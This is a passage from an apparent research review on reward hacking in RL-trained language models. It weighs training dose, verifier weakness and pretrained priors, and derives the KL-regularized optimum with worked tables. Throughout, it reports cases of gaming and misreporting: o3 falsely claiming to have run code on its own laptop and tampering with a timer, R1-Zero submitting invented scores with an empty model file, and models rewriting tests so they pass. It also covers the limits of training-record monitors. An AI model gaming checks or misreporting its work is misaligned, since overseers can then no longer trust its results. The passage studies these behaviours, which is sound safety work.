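The number of steps is how many times the training algorithm updated the model, but some updates can be much larger than others. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. It grew less in their larger language model than in the smaller one over the same number of steps. In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, so a long run with a strong penalty can have many steps but little KL divergence.

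Compute depends on the size of the model and the length of its responses. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum response length after 8,200 steps, each step could use much more compute without updating the model any more often. GPU hours are an even rougher measure, because chips do less arithmetic per hour while a model is generating responses. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have taken about 1.9% as much arithmetic as pretraining, half the 3.8% calculated from GPU hours.

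A large increase in reinforcement learning compute may also change a model less than its size suggests. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much compute when it answers. If hacking changes as slowly as performance does, doubling the reinforcement learning budget might make almost no detectable difference to it.

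KL divergence fits the dose explanation better because it measures how much the model's behavior has changed, but it doesn't show what changed. If a model hacks in 1 of every 1,000 attempts before training and 990 of every 1,000 afterwards, and its responses are otherwise the same, the KL divergence is only about 6.8 nats. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which could add to the divergence without making the model more likely to cheat.

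KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different training methods. In best-of-n sampling, developers leave the model unchanged, draw n responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest. With n = 1,000, the divergence is about 5.9. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for a similar amount of optimization, and concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the two methods.

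Training one model on another's outputs complicates all three measures. DeepSeek trained its V3 chat model partly on reasoning from R1-series models, so the chat model could pick up habits that those models developed through reinforcement learning. The chat model's own reinforcement-learning budget would not account for those habits.

To compare coding with chat in the same model, researchers need separate measures of optimization for each. They can count the training steps spent on each kind of task and measure KL divergence separately on coding prompts and chat prompts. If divergence were about equal on both but hacking were still far more common in coding, that would be evidence against the dose explanation, at least when dose is measured by KL divergence.

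### What the dose explanation predicts

If this view is right, misbehavior should rise with more reinforcement learning even when the verifier stays the same. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report that the share of coding solutions that cheated grew steadily over training while the checks stayed the same. In Zhang's much smaller models, rewarded wrong code did not increase over 400 steps, which may mean that the effect needs longer training or more capable models.

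Such a rise doesn't settle the question, because the same tests can become weaker relative to a model as it improves. If hacking increased while repeated audits found the verifier equally weak throughout, that would favor the dose explanation.

The dose explanation also predicts that misbehavior will spread to tasks outside training. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue the score in general, the model should look for shortcuts even where no verifier rewarded it for finding them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this by comparing models before and after reasoning training, but did not measure how gaming changed during training.

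Weak verifiers could also explain why misbehavior spreads, since a model could learn to cheat on tasks with bad tests and carry the habit elsewhere. To test whether heavy training is enough by itself, researchers could train a model for a long time against a verifier with no known gaps. If it is enough, the model should afterward be more inclined to cheat on tasks with weak tests. If the model is no more inclined to cheat than before, reinforcement learning probably increases hacking only when the verifier rewards hacks.

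## The view that misbehavior comes from pretraining

According to the pretrained-prior explanation, misbehavior comes from what the model could already do before reinforcement learning began, because a verifier can reward a hack only after the model has tried it.

This explanation has two versions. In the selection version, reinforcement learning changes how likely the model's existing responses are, so it selects hacks the model could already produce. In the persona version, pretraining teaches a model to write in the voice of many characters, and its behavior depends on which character fits the text so far. Developers have worked hard on the polite assistant who answers questions in chat, but a long transcript of commands and failing tests may fit a different character better, such as a hurried programmer who does whatever makes the tests pass.

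### Selecting among responses

The best-known evidence for the selection version concerns correct answers, not hacks. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR lets models solve problems that they couldn't solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

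1 − (1 − p)^k.

With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, it shows whether the model can solve the problem at all.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@100, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts, falls from over 99% to 50% on average.

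Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them, often within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. If training had added new abilities, there should have been some problems that only the trained model could solve, no matter how many attempts the base model had.

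They also checked whether the base model would plausibly have written the trained model's responses. On the only two problems checked, the base model assigned them fairly high probability, about as high as its own more typical responses. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, had a different effect and raised pass@k at every k.

The distillation result matters here because a model can also learn hacks by imitating another model. In some of these comparisons, the "base model" had already been trained on another model's outputs. Yue and colleagues' coding runs started from models that developers had fine-tuned, one of them on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. If such a model already shows a behavior, the latest round of reinforcement learning didn't create it, but it may have come from the earlier fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

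### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. When they used an AI judge to check the reasoning as well as the answer, the trained model beat the base model at every k they tested, up to 1,024. But lucky guesses can't account for all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

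In a later reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k falls but dispute what the fall means. They note that training typically samples only about eight responses per problem. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems. In their run, a long stretch of late training raised accuracy on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

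Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during the run, but the model lost more problems than it gained. But failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Better evidence for new ability comes from a run in which Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes among the eight samples. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

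Smaller studies offer mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward, and the base model solved every one within 64 attempts. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a one-billion-parameter model through training and found no change in how it internally represented arithmetic errors, even as its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features related to reasoning that emerged only during reinforcement learning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can combine simple skills into solutions that the base model didn't have. A survey, *Reward Modeling for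 Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a rough consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may add new behavior near the limit of its competence.

The selection version can be true even if Yue and colleagues aren't right about every ability, because many hacks are far easier than the task they replace. Any model that has learned to code can write a function that always returns "true", so that hack doesn't have to originate in reinforcement learning. The dispute matters more for elaborate hacks, such as when o3 searched through a running program for the answer that the scoring code had computed.

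Theory also gives a reason to expect selection. As Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) explain in *Wrong the Same Way*, the ideal result of training with a KL penalty and a pass-or-fail reward is to raise the probability of every accepted response to a task by the same factor. If one in ten accepted responses to a task was a hack before training, one in ten still is afterward. Hacks become more common as rejected responses disappear, but not relative to correct answers.

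Real training departs from this ideal because an update on one task also changes the model's behavior on others. In Li and colleagues' experiment with a tiny multiplication model, hacks made up a larger share of accepted responses after training when the same wrong answer was accepted on many problems than when it was accepted on few. So training can change how common hacks are among accepted responses, even if the hacks come from the base model.

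### Selecting among characters

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic give the fullest statement of the persona version in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They argue that a model has to represent people's goals, beliefs and habits to predict what they write, so pretraining gives it a large stock of human and fictional characters. On their account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant, which users mostly interact with.

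On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code that users didn't ask for can lead it to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly plants security flaws is more likely to be malicious in general. The same training doesn't have this effect if the prompts request insecure code, because following such a request isn't a sign of malice.

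Marks and colleagues also cite a study of models' internals, which found a feature that strongly controlled this kind of broad misbehavior. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another study they cite found that some conversations, such as emotional ones, move a model away from its usual Assistant character. If long coding sessions do the same, the persona version could explain why models misbehave more in coding than in chat, but this goes beyond the evidence Marks and colleagues present.

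A few cases of misbehavior resemble what a hurried programmer might do. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the script that would check its submission, saw that the script never loaded the model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The test had a 15-minute limit, so the remark may have been partly accurate, but a model's stated reason for a hack doesn't prove what caused it.

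o3's false claims are another possible example. It has told users that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro, and that it spent a weekend reading documents it had processed in seconds. In an online discussion of these claims, one commenter argued that o3 was improvising a human character. No user would believe that a chatbot had spent a weekend reading, and o3 had nothing to gain if they did, but a person given the same task might truthfully have said so.

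Another commenter replied that training could have rewarded such claims. An AI judge scoring a response against a checklist might give more credit to an answer that described days of careful work, even if no user would be fooled. Lambert similarly guesses that training rewarded o3's fake tool calls. To test this, researchers would have to look beyond o3's responses and check whether the claims were already common before reinforcement learning, and whether they increased when judges rewarded them. Improvisation is a weaker explanation for o3's tampering with a timer, because that directly raised its score.

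In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a good character protects a model from learning to hack. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution with a rule against gaming evaluations. Before any training that rewarded hacking, the resulting models hacked less than the original on short text tasks, such as writing a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful". When repairing code repositories with impossible tests, they hacked about as often as the original.

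The researchers then trained the models in coding environments that rewarded hacks. The original model's hack rate on one set of impossible coding problems rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution also learned to hack, but they still hacked less than the original on the short text tasks.

This resembles the difference between coding and chat, and it is what we would expect under the persona version if the well-behaved character appeared mainly in short exchanges. But the constitution training may have carried over better to short questions simply because much of it consisted of them. The result does show that a good character gives little protection when a coding verifier rewards hacks.

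### Same pretraining, different hack rates

Models with the same pretraining can hack at very different rates. Thaman measured hack rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The two share a pretrained model but differ in all their later training, so pretraining can't explain the difference in their hack rates.

Defenders can reply that pretraining determines which hacks are available and later training determines how often the model uses them. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary problem solving. Models that had learned to reason only forward or only backward stopped improving on harder problems, while a model that had learned both could select the better strategy for each problem during reinforcement learning. Persona theorists can also reply that V3's fine-tuning gave it a well-formed Assistant persona, whereas R1-Zero went straight from pretraining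 to reinforcement learning.

The first reply may concede too much, because the starting model can also affect the hack rate. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. A model could solve the puzzle, or hack it by changing the numbers or rewriting the test. Only two models learned to hack, and the others got better at the puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked, even after fine-tuning on data that contained a few hacks.

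The models also hacked in different ways. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target number to match a sum it could do. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which began to hack only after fine-tuning on examples from another model, rewrote the test so that it always passed. Both models belong to the same family, so size and fine-tuning must matter as well as pretraining.

Differences between models don't explain why a single model would misbehave more in coding than in chat. Pretraining may supply more usable tricks for code, but ordinary prose contains plenty of flattery, evasion and false confidence, so a pretrained model should also have many bad chat responses available. If those responses rarely survive training, it is probably because raters rejected them or fine-tuning made them rare. Without a measured difference between the two domains before reinforcement learning, the selection version of this view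 explains what hacks look like better than why they are more common in coding.

The persona version is more specific about where misbehavior should appear, and researchers could test it without further training. They could give a model the same problem once as a chat request and once at the end of a long session of failed tests, with the same opportunity to cheat both times. If a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning cheated more after the long session, that would support the persona version.

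### What the pretrained-prior explanation predicts

This view's main prediction is that the base model, sampled on the same tasks, will sometimes produce the hacks seen after training. Zhang's small experiment gives some support for this, but a fair test needs enough samples to catch rare hacks. If a base model produces a hack once in 10,000 attempts, 256 samples have about a 2.5% chance of including it. A training run with 5.3 million responses, as many as R1-Zero's, would include it about 530 times if every task allowed the hack, even if training never made it more common.

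Researchers also have to limit the number of base-model samples in advance, because with enough samples even random text would eventually contain any given hack. A reasonable limit is the number of responses the model produced in training before the hack became common. If a hack spread during training but never appeared in that many base-model samples, that would be strong evidence against the selection version. Reinforcement learning might instead have built the hack in stages, for instance by first making the model more likely to open the test files and then rewarding it for changing them.

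The explanation also predicts that different model families will hack at different rates, and in different ways, under identical training. Khalifa and colleagues' results fit this prediction, but their models differed in size and fine-tuning as well as pretraining. A cleaner test would take models of similar size straight from pretraining and train them on the same tasks, with the same verifier and number of steps. If they all used the same hacks equally often, pretraining would explain little about the form or frequency of hacking.

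## How prior, verifier and dose combine in one formula

A standard result in reinforcement learning combines all three explanations (the prior, the verifier and the dose) in one formula, so we can calculate the effect of changing one while the other two stay fixed.

The formula describes the model that scores highest on the RLHF objective. Here β is again the weight of the KL penalty, not the β in Gao and colleagues' over-optimization curve.

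### Deriving the formula

Take a single prompt. The starting model gives each possible response y a probability π_ref(y). Training chooses new probabilities π(y), which must add up to 1, to make

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

as large as possible. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence.

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing the output of language models, solves this in a few lines of calculus. Adding a little probability to response y changes the objective at the rate

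r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β.

At the best π this rate must be the same for every response. Otherwise, moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the total. It follows that log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for all responses. Taking exponentials gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no other choice of probabilities does as well.

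Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Each of the three explanations corresponds to a term in the formula. The old probability is the prior, although it also reflects any fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The reward is the verifier's output. The dose is 1/β, because a smaller penalty lets the model move further from its starting point for the same reward.

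*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that RLHF and RLVR share this objective, so the formula covers both chat and coding.

### A worked example

Suppose that, before training, a model solves a coding task in 1% of attempts, hacks it in 0.1% and fails honestly in the other 98.9%. The verifier assigns a score of 1 to both correct answers and hacks, and 0 to honest failures.

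At 1/β = 3, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by e³, or about 20. The 1% becomes 0.201, the 0.1% becomes 0.0201, and the honest failures stay at 0.989. These add up to 1.21, and dividing 0.0201 by that total gives a hack rate of 1.7%.

| Dose (1/β) | Correct | Hack | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 16.6% | 1.7% | 81.7% |
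| 10 | 90.5% | 9.1% | 0.4% |

The hack rate rises about ninetyfold, but the task's hacked share stays the same as in the starting model at any dose, so there is still one hack for every ten correct answers.

Now suppose the task is impossible, so the model hacks in 0.1% of attempts and fails honestly in the other 99.9%. No correct answers compete with the hack.

| Hack rate on the impossible task | Before training | 1/β = 3 | 1/β = 10 |
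|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts the hack | 0.1% | 2.0% | 95.7% |
| Verifier accepts the hack, which starts ten times rarer | 0.01% | 0.2% | 68.8% |
| Verifier rejects the hack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With a repaired verifier, every response to the impossible task scores 0, so training has nothing to reinforce and the hack rate stays at 0.1% at any dose. On the solvable task, hacks disappear as the dose rises because training shifts probability from them to correct answers.

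The reason is easiest to see in the odds of a hack against an honest failure:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + (hack's score − failure's score) / β.

In the formula, the dose is only ever multiplied by the verifier's error, so it has no effect when that error is zero. This matches the third possibility raised at the start, that hacking requires both a weak verifier and heavy training. On the impossible task, light training against the weak verifier gives a hack rate of only 2%, and heavy training against the repaired verifier gives 0.1%.

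The prior is a separate term in the log odds, so a larger dose can make up for a smaller prior. Making the hack ten times rarer subtracts about 2.3 from the log odds, and raising 1/β from 10 to 12.3 brings the hack rate back to about 96%.

In this example, catching every trick half the time reduces hacking more than blocking most tricks completely. If the 0.1% consists of ten equally common tricks and developers block nine of them, the effect is the same as making the hack ten times rarer in the prior, and the hack rate at 1/β = 10 is still 69%. If they instead catch all ten half the time, the average score of a hack falls to 0.5. On this task that has the same effect as halving the dose, and the hack rate at 1/β = 10 drops to 13%.

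### Pooled figures and graded scores

Published figures usually pool many tasks, and the pooled hacked share can rise even if the share on each task stays constant. With equal numbers of attempts at the solvable task and the impossible one, hacks make up 17% of all accepted responses before training and 54% at 1/β = 10. The share rises because every accepted response on the impossible task is a hack, and that task now supplies almost half of the accepted responses, up from one in twelve. Li and colleagues calculate that in their multiplication task this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 0.057. A rising hacked share across a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that training reinforces hacks more than correct answers.

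For the hacked share to stay constant, hacks and correct answers must also get equal scores. A test suite naturally scores them equally, but a reward model may rate a hack above an honest answer. If the hack in the solvable example scored 1.2 instead of 1, the hack rate at 1/β = 10 would be 42% instead of 9%. At 1/β = 20, hacks would outnumber correct answers by more than five to one.

In this respect, chat verifiers are more dangerous than coding verifiers. If chat models still hack less, the formula allows three explanations: the dose is smaller, hacks are rarer to begin with, or scoring errors are small or seldom favor the hack.

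### How 1/β relates to a training run

Real training takes many small steps, and developers often use a tiny KL penalty or none, so we can't simply look up 1/β. In an idealized version of training, however, 1/β is proportional to the number of steps. If each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(0.05 × reward), then 400 steps give exactly the formula's result at 1/β = 20, as Li and colleagues confirmed numerically.

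Doses also add up across restarts. Suppose developers train a model to the optimum, make the result the new reference model, and train again with the same penalty. The second round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again, so two rounds are equivalent to one round with half the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives this equivalence for any number of rounds, but the true reward in its experiments differed from what the equivalence predicts.

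Training can stop far short of the formula's optimum, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Its penalty weight of 0.001, taken literally, gives 1/β = 1,000 even before DeepSeek first replaced the reference model. At that dose, almost all responses at the optimum would be accepted on any task where the model could produce an accepted response at all. R1-Zero still failed many problems, so the length of training, not the penalty, limited its dose.

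Without a penalty, the formula no longer picks a single best model. Dymetman points out that if rewards are only 0 or 1, every model that always passes is equally good. One such model might keep the original mixture of accepted responses, while another always gives the same response. In our example, the reward would be the same whether that response was the correct answer or the hack.

A very small penalty doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In theory it favors the model that keeps the original mixture, but a real network may be unable to represent that mixture exactly. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of which the verifier accepts. Once the penalty is small enough, a model that passes 98% of the time but gives one output 88% of the time scores higher than a model that passes 93% of the time and stays close to the original mixture. If that one output were a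 hack, hacks would have risen from 36% to 90% of accepted outputs.

### Wrong answers accepted on one problem or on many

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately. Li and colleagues studied the effect of this sharing in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. Their model, a transformer with 101,706 parameters, had to multiply two digits between 2 and 9, which gives 64 problems. The possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99.

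On each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same designated wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of errors per problem fixed. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time and its hacked share was 0.128.

The formula predicted that the hacked share would stay at 0.128. After 400 training steps, it fell to 0.025 when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose to 0.160 when all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer. The model's accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

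Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 47 on only one of the 64 problems. Whenever the model answers 47 on any of the other 63, the verifier rejects it, and the update makes 47 less likely. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, 47 also becomes less likely on the one problem where it would have earned a reward. If the verifier accepts 47 on every problem, there are no such rejections.

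Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how often the model gives the wrong answer on problems whose verifier accepts it. Roughly, this effect favors the wrong answer if the fraction of its uses that fall on those problems is higher than the model's current pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so a wrong answer can become more common early on and less common later.

Li and colleagues checked this account by giving each problem its own copy of the network. The hacked share no longer depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer. Even when all 64 problems shared one, the hacked share ended lower than it started, and final accuracy was 95.9%.

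The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also had a large effect. The table gives the average change in the hacked share over ten runs.

| Learning rate | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems have the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The increase at a learning rate of 0.001 is weak evidence of amplification. The final hacked shares in those ten runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, slightly below the starting value. At 0.003, the hacked share rose in all ten runs. All these runs had 400 steps, which is another sign that the number of steps alone is a poor measure of dose. Monitoring the reward would not have revealed the hacking, because with the same wrong answer on every problem, the model ended with almost full reward at each of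 the three higher learning rates.

A KL penalty brought the results back toward the formula's predictions, but this didn't always help. When each problem had its own wrong answer, a penalty weight of 0.3 kept the hacked share at its starting value, although training without the penalty would have removed most of the hacks. The penalty also cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Coding has both kinds of hack. The leap-year program with three stored answers is useless on any other task, while rewriting the test file works on almost every task that allows it. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why hacking grew in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, where models could rewrite the test, but not in Zhang's, where each test suite had its own gaps. They haven't measured this in either study. The difference also doesn't clearly separate coding from chat, because flattery might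 work on almost any chat prompt.

The distinction does matter for repairing verifiers. In another experiment, the researchers took a verifier with both kinds of error and compared two repairs that removed equally many errors. Accuracy reached 98.7% after they removed the wrong answer common to all problems, but 90.9% after they removed the wrong answers specific to each problem. At the higher learning rate of 0.003, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. Counting hackable tasks, as Rajan's audit did, would make the two repairs look equally good.

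### When the hacked share grows

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives an exact condition for the hacked share to grow. The result assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, no KL penalty, and training that moves smoothly in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest.

They sort responses into correct answers (G), hacks (H) and rejected responses (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the log of its probability, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that group more likely. If q is the current hacked share, it grows exactly when

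(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. For given gradients it increases with the hacked share, so training reinforces hacks more when they earn more of the reward. The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", can be positive or negative. It is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. This might happen, for instance, if a coding model learned to read test files while debugging and the same habit helped it find answers to copy.

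In the simplest case, a task has one response of each kind and each response has its own parameter. Training then favors whichever accepted response is already more common. In the solvable task from earlier, correct answers start at 1% and hacks at 0.1%. The hack rate would rise briefly to about 0.6%, then fall to about 0.12% by the time the model passes 99% of the time, whereas the formula gives about 9%. If the hack started at 1% and the correct answer at 0.1%, the model would end up hacking almost every time.

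So the same training could remove hacks from tasks the model can often solve and entrench them on tasks it rarely can. The prior would then matter more than it does in the formula, because a small early lead can decide the outcome.

Correct answers can increase even as the hacked share grows. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 80% while the hacked share rises from 20% to 30%, correct answers increase from 40% of attempts to 56%. If the hacked share rises to 60% instead, they fall to 32%, although the reward goes up by the same amount. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout training when the hacked share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

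They also tested a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last pair was correct, so copying the hint was a hack. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected examples, then applied reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

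The pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, and the pattern was the same in all five runs. Hacks were already more common than correct answers before reinforcement learning, and copying the hint worked on every prompt. For both reasons, we would expect reinforcement learning to favor hacks.

Each run used only 320 responses, so a small amount of reinforcement learning was enough for hacking to take over when the verifier ignored five-sixths of the answer and the model had already been trained to exploit it. That starting point was artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how often hacking takes over in ordinary training.

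### What the training record can reveal

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect hacks from the training record alone. The record includes every prompt, response, reward and parameter update, but no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts.

The proof compares two possible situations with the same verifier, starting model and random choices. In the first, every response that the verifier accepts is correct. In the second, some accepted responses are hacks. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, which are the same in both situations, so both produce the same updates and the same record. A monitor that relies only on the record must therefore raise an alarm in both cases or in neither, no matter how much of this data it has.

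A similar argument shows that no adjustment based only on the record, including the KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers. The KL penalty limits how far the hack rate can move from its starting value, but not in which direction. The limit is also loose. The hack rate can change by at most √(KL/2), which is 10 percentage points at a KL divergence of 0.02. At a divergence of 2, the formula gives 100 points, which is no limit at all.

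The proof doesn't apply to a monitor that has information about the task beyond what the verifier supplies. For example, a programmer who sees a table of stored answers can recognize it as a hack, and so can an AI monitor that has some information about what a proper solution looks like.

Checking even a modest share of responses for correctness can be enough to prevent most hacks. In the Qwen2 experiment, the researchers repeated the training but checked a random quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, and used the results to steer the model away from hacks. The model ended with 95.2% correct responses and 4.4% hacks, compared with 2.2% correct in the runs without these checks, which used the same starting model and number of training responses. The checks were always right, which human reviewers would not be.

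## Experiments that change the verifier and keep the training fixed

The formula predicts that changing only the verifier will change how much a model hacks. To test this, researchers can train two copies of a model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, each with a different verifier, and then score both with a more reliable check. The copies have the same prior and, measured in steps, the same dose. If one hacks much more than the other, the verifier is the likely cause, although a single pair of runs can differ by chance.

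### Logic puzzles with and without a gap

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles that describe several trains and their cars and list which trains go east and which go west. The model has to find a rule that explains the difference. For example, suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that trains with a red car go east. A model can instead write that train0 goes east and train1 goes west, which gets both trains right but isn't a rule.

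One verifier applied the answer to the listed trains and accepted it if every train got the right direction, so it accepted both the list and the rule. The other verifier renamed every train and car before checking the answer. The rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each and tracked both verifiers' scores, out of a maximum of 10, throughout. For the copy trained without renaming, the two scores rose together for about 250 steps. Then the score without renaming kept rising while the score with renaming leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. For the copy trained with renaming, the difference stayed near zero.

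This is direct evidence for the evaluator-advantage explanation, because the runs differed only in the verifier. But the amount of training mattered too. If both runs had stopped at step 200, the researchers would have seen almost no difference between their results.

Another comparison suggests that RLVR in general doesn't teach this shortcut. The released Olmo 3 model of the same size, which its developer had trained with RLVR, didn't list examples on any of 1,000 test puzzles. It solved only 30% of the easiest group, so it could often have scored higher by listing.

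Helff and colleagues did only one run per verifier, all on one kind of puzzle. A gap of 3.5 points out of 10 is too large to dismiss as chance, but another pair of runs might diverge earlier or later.

### Medical and science answers under two AI judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with open-ended questions, which are closer to chat than to coding. Each question came with a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for a good answer. An AI judge decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

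The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of question type (medical or science) and judge (the weak GPT-4o-mini or the strong GPT-OSS-120B). All four runs used the same training settings, including a small KL penalty. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers but had no part in the training. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel on about 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria. The strong judge disagreed on about 8% of each.

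Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint and calculated what share all three panel members rejected.

| Wrongly credited share of new gains | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

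Under the strong judge, the share had no upward trend. These runs vary both the quality of the verifier and the amount of training, in a setting other than coding. The results are closer to the third possibility, that misbehavior grows when a model is trained heavily against a weak verifier. If the amount of training were the only cause, the share should have risen under both judges. A weak verifier alone, if its weakness stayed constant, should have produced a share that was high from the start and stayed level.

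The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if wrong credits don't become more common. Suppose the weak judge newly credits 100 criteria early in training, 39 of them wrongly. If correct credits later fall from 61 to 21 while wrong credits stay at 39, the wrong share rises from 39% to 65%. Some of the observed increase may therefore come from real improvements running out.

But the answers also got worse. On HealthBench, a medical test that physicians helped write, the model trained under the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained under the strong judge improved until about step 350 and then kept nearly all of its gain.

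The problem also appeared in larger models. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the wrongly credited share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Each setting had only one run, but the results were similar across the three sizes.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer satisfied only one part. This hack could therefore still work with the stronger judge, but it worked less often.

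### A strong judge with a poor rubric

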